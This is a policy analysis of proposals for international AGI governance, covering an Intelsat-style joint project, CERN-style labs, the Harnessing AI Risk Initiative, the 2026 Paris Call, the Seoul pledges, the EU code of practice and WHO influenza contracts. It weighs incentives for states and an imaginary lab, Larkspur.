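"Frontier training" here means any run above 10²⁷ computing operations, a limit the project could change. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would take about four months to reach it. A company could exceed the limit only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that its model was not learning to do a meaningful part of AI research by itself.

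The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down at dangerous moments.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing a lab, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). But the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' consent, and without it the allies might have no veto. Equity held by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, and non-members' equity carried no votes either, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78% of the votes, which is more than the two-thirds needed for major decisions.

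### What China would see in the offer

China could apply to join but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, partly to make Chinese participation more likely, but it could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

As a member, China could buy advanced chips again. In return, it would have to stop its own frontier training or ask an American-led board for permission to continue. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few to block anything by itself.

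China could instead remain a non-member in good standing. The plan gives these countries 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If every country except the nine founders took up the offer, China would get about 1% of the equity. If the project earned $1 trillion a year in profit, China's share would be $10 billion a year, or about $7 per citizen. That share would look large only if AGI made the world economy grow enormously, which Forethought considers possible.

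Trade and the promise of sovereignty would matter more to Beijing than $7 a head. But China would have to give up its own frontier programme to get them, and both would depend on a government it distrusts. It would probably accept only if it had already concluded that it was losing the race.

### What India and an American lab would see

India would also get a share of about 1%, but it would give up much less in return because it has no frontier programme to stop. It sells a lot of software services abroad and would be hurt by being cut out of AI trade, so staying in good standing would benefit it in the short run.

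But the plan promises advanced chips only to members, so India would have a reason to join properly. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and if the project cost that much, India could buy a seat for a little over $10 billion. India's long refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that it would still dislike a system with nine permanent founders.

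An American lab would have less choice, because its government would be a member and could impose the training limit by law. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary lab, is one of four American companies that each expect to earn $40 billion a year from future frontier models. The project hires one of them for $60 billion a year and owns whatever it builds. If each company has a one-in-four chance of getting the contract, Larkspur's expected income from it is $15 billion a year. Larkspur would support the project only if it were more than two-thirds sure of being chosen, and the three companies that expected to lose would lobby against it.

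Larkspur might buy equity as compensation, but the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion. Larkspur could also try to move abroad, but few countries would want to host it, because any country that let it train above the limit would lose its good standing.

### Would a share stop theft and racing?

Forethought wants outsiders to benefit mainly because some of them could do serious harm. A country that expects nothing from the project has more reason to steal its models, or to rush out its own with little attention to safety, than one that would risk losing a share of the profits. Forethought also considers sharing fairer, and admits that the project's small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

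The argument works better for racing than for theft. Frontier training needs huge data centres, so members would probably notice it and withdraw the benefits. Theft is easier to hide. Suppose good standing is worth 10 to a country and a stolen model is worth 12. If its spies have a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 6. If members have a 40% chance of discovering who did it, the expected loss is only 4, so the country does better by accepting the money and also trying to steal the model. Good standing would have to be worth more than 15 to deter the attempt.

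A superpower deciding whether to keep racing would compare the offer with its chance of victory. In the earlier example of two racing superpowers, the one that was behind had a 25% chance of a victory worth 2, so racing was worth 0.5 to it. It would accept good standing if that were worth more than 0.5. If it thought the project had only a 50% chance of keeping its promises, the promised benefits would have to be worth more than 1, which is half the value of victory.

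### Whether outsiders could believe the promise

The largest payments would fall due after the project had built AGI. By then the members might no longer need anything from outsiders, and a country that had stopped its own programme years earlier would have no good way to punish them for not paying. Intelsat customers did not have this problem, because they could see at once whether the telephone circuits they paid for worked.

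The draft treaty further weakens the promise. Two-thirds of the votes are enough to declare a country no longer in good standing or to amend the treaty. The United States and the other founders have 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, so they could vote to divide the outsiders' 10% among themselves.

Forethought's proposal includes safeguards for the founders against betrayal by the United States. Each founder's leaders would have switches that could disable the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder part of the key, so that using the models would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. In a note to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that Washington might not accept the switches. A milder alternative would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. Neither version gives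 non-members such protection.

The 2025 report on Intelsat left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The later plan doesn't settle this for outsiders. The project could give China and India parts of the key, though Washington would probably object. It could more easily start paying outsiders with its first commercial models, so that they had several years of income before they had to rely on a promise about AGI.

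*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that foreigners buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, with measures to reduce the risk of government seizure. It argues that this is more practical than an Intelsat for AGI, especially if AGI is near. A shareholder who loses confidence can sell while the shares still have value, whereas a country that has shut down its AI programme cannot quickly rebuild it. Share ownership only partly solves the problem, because Washington could still freeze Chinese shareholdings.

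### Whether the United States would take part

The plan cannot work without the United States, which might prefer to act alone. Forethought lists several reasons for it to share the project: other countries would pay part of the cost, their researchers would be more willing to help, and their chip suppliers would serve the project first. Some American researchers might also prefer an international project to one run by their own government.

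If these rewards were not enough, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China or close their markets. They could also start a joint laboratory without a superpower, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker that broke an American near-monopoly. Forethought thinks the threats would not have to be very credible, because the plan leaves the US government in charge of most decisions.

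The Intelsat precedent only partly supports this reply. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. The United States shared ownership anyway, partly because it needed ground stations abroad, but largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system alone would have undermined. An American AI lab does not need ground stations, because it can already serve foreign customers over the internet. It depends more on foreign chip suppliers than COMSAT did on foreign satellite makers, but Taiwan, the supplier whose refusal would hurt it soonest, is not among the founders.

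Sharing the cost may not tempt Washington much either while American companies are raising hundreds of billions of dollars a year on their own. It would matter more for a single project costing $1 trillion or more. Forethought thinks a joint project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, because allies afraid of being left powerless would then make much stronger threats. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet.

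### A project without China

A project of American allies might make China speed up its own AI development. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, but it prefers such a project to one led by the UN. It considers a UN project less feasible, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian states, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. To reduce the danger, it proposes inviting China to join later, offering it benefits if it stays out, and building a lead large enough that the project could slow down.

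To get that lead, the project would train much larger models than anyone else. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but says it would "gladly" accept that in return for more control over how AGI develops. Beijing might see only that its rivals had pooled their money and chips and were asking it to stop. It would have to judge the offer of good standing as the project pulled ahead.

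Intersputnik's small size is weak evidence that a Chinese rival would also stay small. Intersputnik stayed small partly because Soviet satellite technology lagged and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. Chinese labs are much closer to the American frontier, their models already have users abroad, and China has its own AI organisation through which it can recruit partners.

Forethought's support for the plan is tentative. Its author worries about slow decisions and about putting so much power in one project, and expects many of the details to be wrong. In the newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right, well-regulated private labs might do nearly as well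 as a joint project, and there would be less reason to risk provoking China.

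## A joint laboratory open to outside states and companies

Forethought's project would need the United States to lead it. A joint laboratory could start without either superpower and let outside governments and companies take part on more limited terms. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in the 1950s. The United States has never joined CERN, but it paid for part of the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main machine.

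### Taking part in CERN without joining

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, nearly all of them European. Since 2010 any state has been able to apply for membership, but most non-European countries have chosen a lesser status. The Council in the last column is CERN's governing body.

| Status | States | What they pay | Say in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 25 | A share of the budget in proportion to national income | A vote |
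| Associate member | 11, including India, Brazil and Ukraine | At least 10% of a member's share, and at least 1 million Swiss francs a year | A seat except at closed sessions, but no vote |
| Observer | United States and Japan | A large contribution to a major project | A seat at open sessions and at restricted ones about that project, but no vote |
| Cooperation agreement | 45, including China and the two observers | Whatever each project's terms require | None |

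CERN's associate members pay less than full members and receive fewer benefits. A state preparing for full membership starts at 25% of a full member's share, compared with 10% for other associates, and its payments then rise.

CERN has described observer status as a way to keep formal contact with states that cannot join or are not ready to. For the current upgrade of its main collider, CERN (2019) put the minimum contribution for observer status at 25 million Swiss francs.

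Research institutes also sign agreements themselves. CERN pays for its accelerators but only part of the cost of the experiments. The institutes in each experiment and their funding agencies therefore sign a memorandum listing the money or equipment each will provide. This allows a Chinese university to help build a detector even though China has no seat on the CERN Council. A joint AI laboratory could sign similar memoranda with companies if their governments did not object.

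### What the United States bought in 1997

In the 1990s CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring. The United States had started building a rival machine in Texas but abandoned it, largely because its cost kept rising. American physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies would soon have to go to Geneva.

On 8 December 1997 the American government agreed to contribute $531 million in goods and services to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to CERN (1997), $200 million was for the accelerator and $331 million for its two largest detectors. Of the accelerator money, three American national laboratories would spend $110 million on designing and making components, and $90 million would buy materials from American companies. In a speech included in the American Physical Society's *US CERN Agreement on the LHC*, the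 energy secretary, Federico Peña, put the contribution at about 10% of the cost of the collider and detectors, and promised that the work would be done in the United States.

In return, about a quarter of America's experimental particle physicists expected to do research at the collider. The agreement also recognised the physicists' international guidelines on open access to accelerators, which no international agreement had done before. Money from the United States and other non-members let CERN plan for the collider to reach full energy three years earlier.

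United States representatives first attended the Council eleven days after the signing, as observers without a vote. CERN (1997) reports that the members resolved at that session to run an older collider for an extra year if they could, and urged every country whose physicists used it to pay more. The United States could therefore be asked for money under a resolution it had no vote on.

This had already annoyed Congress. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that the United States had "no formal management role" and that some CERN members were cutting their own contributions while asking Americans for more. He also disliked paying for the accelerator, which the host traditionally funded. The American Institute of Physics' *Progress Reported on US Contribution for Large Hadron Collider* (1997) records that in May of that year he won a firmer cap on the American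 contribution, open access, a management role he considered appropriate, and a commitment on reciprocal contributions to the next big collider, wherever it was built. CERN also took responsibility for any cost overruns.

The commitment on the next collider did not satisfy everyone. Joe Barton, whose Texas district contained the abandoned tunnel, had threatened to block all funding until CERN agreed on how countries would build the next collider, and AIP's *Outlook on LHC Agreement* (1997) described this as still unsettled in December. The United States nevertheless paid its contribution in full and completed it on budget and ahead of schedule. SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based development, then expected Americans to be the largest national group at the collider. A 2015 agreement opened the way for CERN to take part in experiments in the United States.

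CERN shows that a superpower will sometimes pay for a project it does not control. It helped that the US contribution was capped and spent at home, but the United States also needed CERN's collider because it had given up on building its own. In AI, the United States already has the best machines, and the middle powers want access to them.

The contribution was also easy to separate from the rest of the project. An American laboratory could build a magnet and ship it to Geneva without learning or revealing much that mattered commercially. A government could contribute chips or testing tools to a joint AI laboratory in the same way. Training methods are harder to contribute, because they lose most of their value once competitors have them.

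### How CERN removed Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN too, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks, but ending the scientific work took much longer. CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council decided in December 2023 not to renew Russia's agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

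CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running the experiments, and equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 scientists could stay because they found posts at institutes elsewhere. The experiments gave the tasks of those who had to leave to new people, which CERN's research director thought had worked in most cases.

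Russia kept a link to CERN through the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, at Dubna near Moscow. The institute is formally an international organisation with its own CERN agreement, although Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. The CERN Council voted on excluding it in June 2024 but did not reach the required two-thirds majority. According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, many members abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion. The institute can continue existing work but not start new projects.

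Removing a full member can be harder still. Russia remains in ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, because ITER's rules do not allow members to expel one another. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* reports that Russia contributes 9.1% of the project and supplies specialised parts, including one of the large magnet coils.

A fixed-term agreement is a safer way for an AI laboratory to admit a superpower than permanent membership, but five years is too long a term in a field that changes every few months. The outsider would also keep what it had learned after the agreement expired. A physicist leaving CERN takes little that is secret, because CERN publishes its physics, but someone leaving an AI laboratory could take a training method or a copy of a model. The laboratory would therefore have to decide, before outsiders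 arrive, what they may see.

### A laboratory run by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues base their case for a joint middle-power project on how the costs of training and running a model differ. Running costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same whether ten million people use the model or a billion, so ten countries that train one model together spend far less than ten that train one each.

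They start from an estimate of $480 million for the most expensive training run of 2025 and multiply it by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024:

$0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion in 2028

If ten countries split the costs equally, each would pay $660 million for a $6.6 billion training run and about $2 billion for a $20.6 billion cluster. But a leading lab may pay for several of each in a year. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that the underlying data are unreliable, and they mention a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. If a cluster cost $200 billion, each country would owe $20 billion, and several governments would probably drop out.

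The EU has made a start by committing more than €20 billion and planning five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 AI chips. By Brookings' estimate, the five biggest American spenders will invest that sum about every 12 days in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. It could concentrate on new methods and on making models reliable enough for hospitals or governments. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. But Mistral's newest large model is about a year behind its American competitors. A joint laboratory might well produce a dependable model that its members control. The model would be useful for defence or tax records, where a foreign supplier could cut off the service, but it would not attract a superpower that already has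 something better.

The partnership would try to avoid data centres in non-member states and foreign-owned ones in member states, though it might rent some at first. Whoever runs the machines could copy the data and algorithms, tamper with the model, or shut it off in a crisis. Owning its own data centres would solve only part of this problem, because the chips would still come mostly from American companies, and the US government could stop future deliveries.

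This preference also rules out the easiest contribution an outsider could make. The United States contributed American-made equipment to CERN, and the equivalent for AI would be computing time in American data centres. Under the partnership's approach, an outside government or cloud company would do better to deliver chips to a member's territory and give up control of them. Abecassis and colleagues say their view of foreign computing power could change if better hardware security made such interference much harder.

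The proposal for a joint laboratory gives less detail on how others would join later. Participation could range from founding members to "research partners", with limits for national security. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Companies might share data in return for preferential access. The proposal does not set a price for becoming a research partner, list a partner's rights, or include separate terms for the United States, China or their labs. A research partner would probably have much the same position as a state with a CERN cooperation agreement.

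The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, from February 2026, sets more definite terms for other middle powers. Countries such as Britain or Canada could use the EU's gigafactories if they paid a reasonable share and gave Europeans access to their own computing power. The club would start with development and leave common rules for later, because most middle powers are more interested in innovation than in regulation. This would make it easier to join, but a laboratory without common rules would not restrain anyone's AI development and might add another competitor to the race.

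### The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a 2024 plan led by the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi, would put the laboratory and the rules in the same organisation. It proposed that states write a treaty in an assembly modelled on the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787. The treaty would create an agency to set safety standards and ban dangerous AI, another to certify secure computer systems, and a laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

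States and companies would jointly own the laboratory, but the states would run it. Most of the money would come from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private lenders, who would expect repayment from the laboratory's sales. Private investors could receive non-voting shares. Member governments would help by agreeing in advance to buy the laboratory's services.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes that AI labs that join contribute staff, skills and part of their intellectual property. In return, they would get a share of the revenue and permanent access to the joint laboratory's core technology, and could keep selling their own products within safety limits. The first seven states and labs to join would also get better financial terms and more say in decisions for a time.

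The United States and China could join whenever they liked, but the participation of either would be suspended until the other joined as well.

One reason for such a suspension rule is that it would stop the first superpower to join from taking over the assembly, which would count votes mainly by population and GDP. In early 2024 the organisers held talks with the UN missions of four African and South American states that together had 120 million people and a GDP of $1.4 trillion. If those four had founded the organisation and the United States had then joined alone, with about 340 million people and a GDP of about $30 trillion, it would have had 74% of the members' population and 96% of their GDP. With population and GDP counting equally, that would have given it about 85% of the votes.

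### Suspended until the other joins

The rule also changes what each superpower risks by joining. Suppose each would gain 2 if both joined. If only one joined and had to restrain its labs, it would lose 3, while its rival would gain 3 by racing ahead.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one joins | −3 for the one that joins, 3 for the other | 0 each |
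| Neither joins | 0 each | 0 each |

Without the rule, each superpower does better by staying out, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival joins, and 0 instead of −3 if its rival doesn't, so neither joins. With the rule, staying out always gives 0, while joining gives 2 if the other joins and 0 if it doesn't. Joining can no longer leave a superpower worse off, and neither can gain from the other's restraint without restraining itself. A participation threshold works the same way.

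This is a strength of the design, but it requires both governments to prefer joint membership to the present situation. If American leaders expected to win the race, joint membership might be worth −1 to them, and they would stay out. China would then remain suspended for as long as the United States stayed out.

Each superpower could therefore veto the other's membership by not joining. Suppose China would benefit from full membership without the United States, because it would get the laboratory's technology and new allies. The United States could deny China those benefits by staying out, and China could do the same to the United States.

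Guerreschi's rule would also remove a form of pressure that other plans depend on. The middle-power treaty relies on the expectation that once one superpower joins, the other will face isolation from most of the world economy. Under Guerreschi's rule, the first superpower to join would not add to this pressure, because its membership would not yet have started.

Neither superpower could veto the laboratory itself. The *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* is a later version of the proposal from the Trustless Computing Association, the Geneva non-profit that Guerreschi founded. It answers the objection about vetoes by saying other states would have strong reasons to build the laboratory first. They could do so, but the organisation's ban on dangerous AI would not apply to the American and Chinese labs most likely to develop such AI.

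The advantages for early joiners would help persuade the superpowers to join sooner only if the timing were right. Suppose the advantages last five years. If the five years begin when a superpower signs, China might sign in 2027 and lose its advantages before the United States joined in 2033. The United States could wait for them to expire. If the five years begin when the suspension ends, China keeps its advantages but has little reason to sign early.

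A time limit would weaken each superpower's veto over the other's entry. The first to sign could have CERN-style observer status while it waited, and could pay for single projects. After three years it could either become a full member without its rival or leave. The rival could then delay its entry but not prevent it. The smaller members would need some other protection against being outvoted, such as a limit like Intelsat's on any one country's votes.

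### How little support the initiative found

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative planned its first summit for June 2024 in Geneva. That spring, Guerreschi postponed it and wrote in the initiative's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that he had to "admit defeat". Seven states and three of the top five American labs had shown some interest, but only one small state, which he did not name, had agreed to take part.

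He tried again that September through a new group of non-profits, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. (The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.) The coalition aimed to recruit three to seven states by December 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. In a fundraising appeal from around the start of 2026, Guerreschi listed ten member organisations and more than 40 advisers but no member states. The coalition had received $60,000 in total.

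By then he had also dropped his original plan to gather small states first and let the superpowers follow. He now argued that a treaty signed by a hundred countries would not matter without the United States and China, and was trying to reach people who might persuade President Trump to propose one with Xi Jinping. The coalition planned an invitation-only symposium for June 2026, according to its programme (Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, 2026).

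It would be unfair to blame the paired-entry rule for this, because the initiative had one full-time volunteer and no government sponsor when it called off the summit, whereas CERN began with 12 governments behind it. But the initiative had expected small states to be the easiest to convince, and only one of them joined, even when it offered them special advantages.

### Would a leading lab join?

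The organisers accepted that American companies must answer to their shareholders, and promised terms that would raise a participating lab's market value, but that promise is hard to believe for a frontier lab.

Larkspur, the imaginary American lab, expects to earn $40 billion a year from its future models. Suppose the joint laboratory uses Larkspur's methods to earn $5 billion a year and pays Larkspur a fifth of that, $1 billion. Larkspur would lose by joining if competition from the laboratory took more than 2.5% of its expected profit. Permanent access to the laboratory's technology would be worth little to Larkspur if it already spent several times as much on computing power as the laboratory did, unless the laboratory discovered something Larkspur had missed.

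Joining would be much more attractive to a lab well behind the frontier. A lab that could spend only $1 billion on computing power would get access to technology developed with 15 times as much, and it would have few customers to lose. So the joint laboratory would probably attract companies that are trying to catch up. They could bring good researchers, but their membership would not bring the most capable models under the organisation's rules.

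The laboratory might also fall behind quickly. The organisers expected that its $15 billion would have to grow five- to tenfold a year unless someone found much more efficient methods. At the lower rate, it would need $75 billion in the second year and $375 billion in the third. Those numbers look too high. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it would need about $86 billion in the third year. A group of rich countries could conceivably raise that, but the four states in the early talks had only $130 billion between them in sovereign wealth funds.

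Larkspur's answer could change if investors stopped paying for ever larger models. Like American physicists after Congress cancelled the Texas collider, it would then find a shared machine much better than none. It might also join if membership were required to sell in Europe or buy chips. Neither is true at present, and American companies are still spending heavily.

A smaller agreement seems more realistic. Larkspur could join one project, such as research on detecting deception in AI models, and contribute money, staff or access to an older model, much as institutes do for a single experiment at CERN. It would keep its newest models and training methods to itself. Private donors recently offered CERN support on similar terms, pledging about $1 billion towards its proposed next collider, according to CERN, although only states can vote in its Council. Such an agreement would not limit what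 Larkspur builds, but its shareholders would have little reason to object.

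## AI companies that sign without their governments

A lab can make promises directly to foreign governments without joining a joint project. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did so by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that their own government did not sign. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting, and about 50 people took part, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Seven other companies also signed: Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. China, Google and Meta did not.

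The official lists of signatories differ slightly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian prime minister's office left out those three states and named all ten companies, along with four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that the three countries' leaders attended the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted everyone there as a signatory.

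Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who announced the American exemption from the minimum tax, also took part. His presence suggests that the US government knew what its companies were signing and chose not to stop them. It does not mean that the government agreed with the text, and the declaration would not prevent it from objecting later.

### What the signatories promised

The declaration mixes firm commitments with points that the signatories only "recognize" or "acknowledge". The table separates the two, using the text that Government.nl published.

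| Who | What they commit to | What they only recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks; have a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use; support independent testing where appropriate | The danger that people will remove a model's safeguards; the need for constant risk management and for protecting researchers who report problems |
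| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| Everyone | Create a common framework for testing models and managing risk; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The value of reporting serious incidents in a consistent way, and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |

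The text sets no deadlines, no penalties and no common limit on acceptable risk. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

Some of the promises are narrow. A developer must be able to shut a model down, but the text does not specify when it should. This promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Developers agree to support outside testing only in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a lab that already admits testers on its own terms may not have to change anything.

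The declaration's strictest sentence commits all signatories to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is awkward for a lab whose government did not sign. If the competent authority for OpenAI's training is American, the US government decides what that commitment requires of it. Other governments could set standards only for what OpenAI does or sells on their territory, and they could do that without the declaration.

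Seven weeks earlier, governments had asked for more in a statement of their own. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, and 22 political leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. They called for mandatory testing of models before release, and wanted companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Paris statement, negotiated with the companies, supports testing only "where appropriate". The weaker wording may have been needed to get the companies to sign, although the negotiators have not said so.

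### What became of the Seoul pledges

The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first text to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). But companies had made more specific pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the pledges a significant step forward in transparency.

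Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining what level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company chose its own level, so two labs could both keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

Most of the companies published a safety policy, which was the easiest part of the pledge to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, lists 12 companies with published policies, ten of them among the original 16 signatories. Zhipu and Mistral were not on the list, and xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline.

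It proved harder to hold companies to their other promises. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the matter went no further. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which it could do because it had set them itself. That November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement criticising the decision.

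In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed a safety pledge in Seoul, the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist, saying it had helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu may have been a poor candidate for leniency anyway, but other Chinese labs will have noticed that the pledge did not protect it.

### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

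The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way for AI companies to sign without their governments. It is much more specific than the Paris Call. A signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It brings in independent evaluators unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it cannot find qualified evaluators. It also reports incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

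About two dozen companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. No major Chinese lab was among the first signatories.

Meta or a Chinese lab must still obey the law if it refuses to sign, and must show by other means that it complies. The Commission has said that non-signatories may face more requests for information. Signatories get a clearer idea of what the regulator will accept. Google probably signed the EU code but not the Paris Call because the code makes an existing duty easier to meet, while the Call would only have added promises.

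Enforcement is still new. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these companies on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary lab in a superpower that stays outside, has revenue of $50 billion a year. Its maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If complying cost $1 billion a year and Larkspur expected a maximum fine every second year, it would save $250 million a year by ignoring the rules. But the Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing its European customers would be a much more serious threat to Larkspur than the fine.

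The threat's credibility also depends on whether the EU is willing to carry it out. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept applying its digital rules to American firms. The Commission has a law that applies to American labs, but a large fine could lead to US restrictions on European companies.

### Contracts for virus samples

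The World Health Organization (WHO) binds companies in another way, by controlling something they need. In late 2006 Indonesia began withholding bird flu samples from the WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

Under the framework, national laboratories share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic with a network that the WHO coordinates. A company that wants these samples signs a contract with the WHO. If it makes vaccines or antiviral drugs, it must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing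 countries. A company that chose the first two and made 50 million doses a month would have to donate at least five million doses each month and reserve at least another five million for the WHO to buy.

Manufacturers that use the network also pay towards it every year. The framework set their total contribution at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million.

The WHO signs the contract with the company, not its government, so it can sign with a manufacturer in a non-member state as long as the manufacturer wants the samples. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but that did not by itself release any American company from a contract.

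The weak point is that the framework's contracts cover physical samples, which a company may not need. Laboratories can now read a virus's genetic code and publish it, and a manufacturer can sometimes make a vaccine from the published sequence without signing a contract.

WHO members tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex with the details, and it takes effect only after 60 ratifications. Even then, the WHO would have to sign contracts with the manufacturers.

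An AI organisation would need its own equivalent of the virus samples. Chips would be the strongest candidate, if the states that supply them agreed. Warnings about attacks and failures at other labs might also work. So might government tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because a company would find such tests hard to develop alone. Larkspur could receive these benefits if it signed a contract to report its own incidents and admit evaluators.

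The Paris Call's signatories agreed to put their non-sensitive findings in a public repository, which might include testing tools and the results of stress tests. Google and Meta can use all of it without signing, which removes part of the incentive to sign. Publishing is probably still right for most safety research, since everyone benefits when a competitor's model is safer. Withholding an urgent warning from a lab because it had not signed would be hard to defend. An organisation could more reasonably give only companies that have signed early access, technical help and a part in designing the tests.

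### Why a lab would sign

Ten companies signed the Paris Call, although it offers neither easier access to a market, as the EU code does, nor material, as the influenza framework does. One likely reason is that they wanted a say in the standards. Under the declaration, developers work on the common testing framework alongside governments and researchers. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the G7 in June for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing". A lab that helps to write a test can make sure that the test is practical and that its own models are likely to pass.

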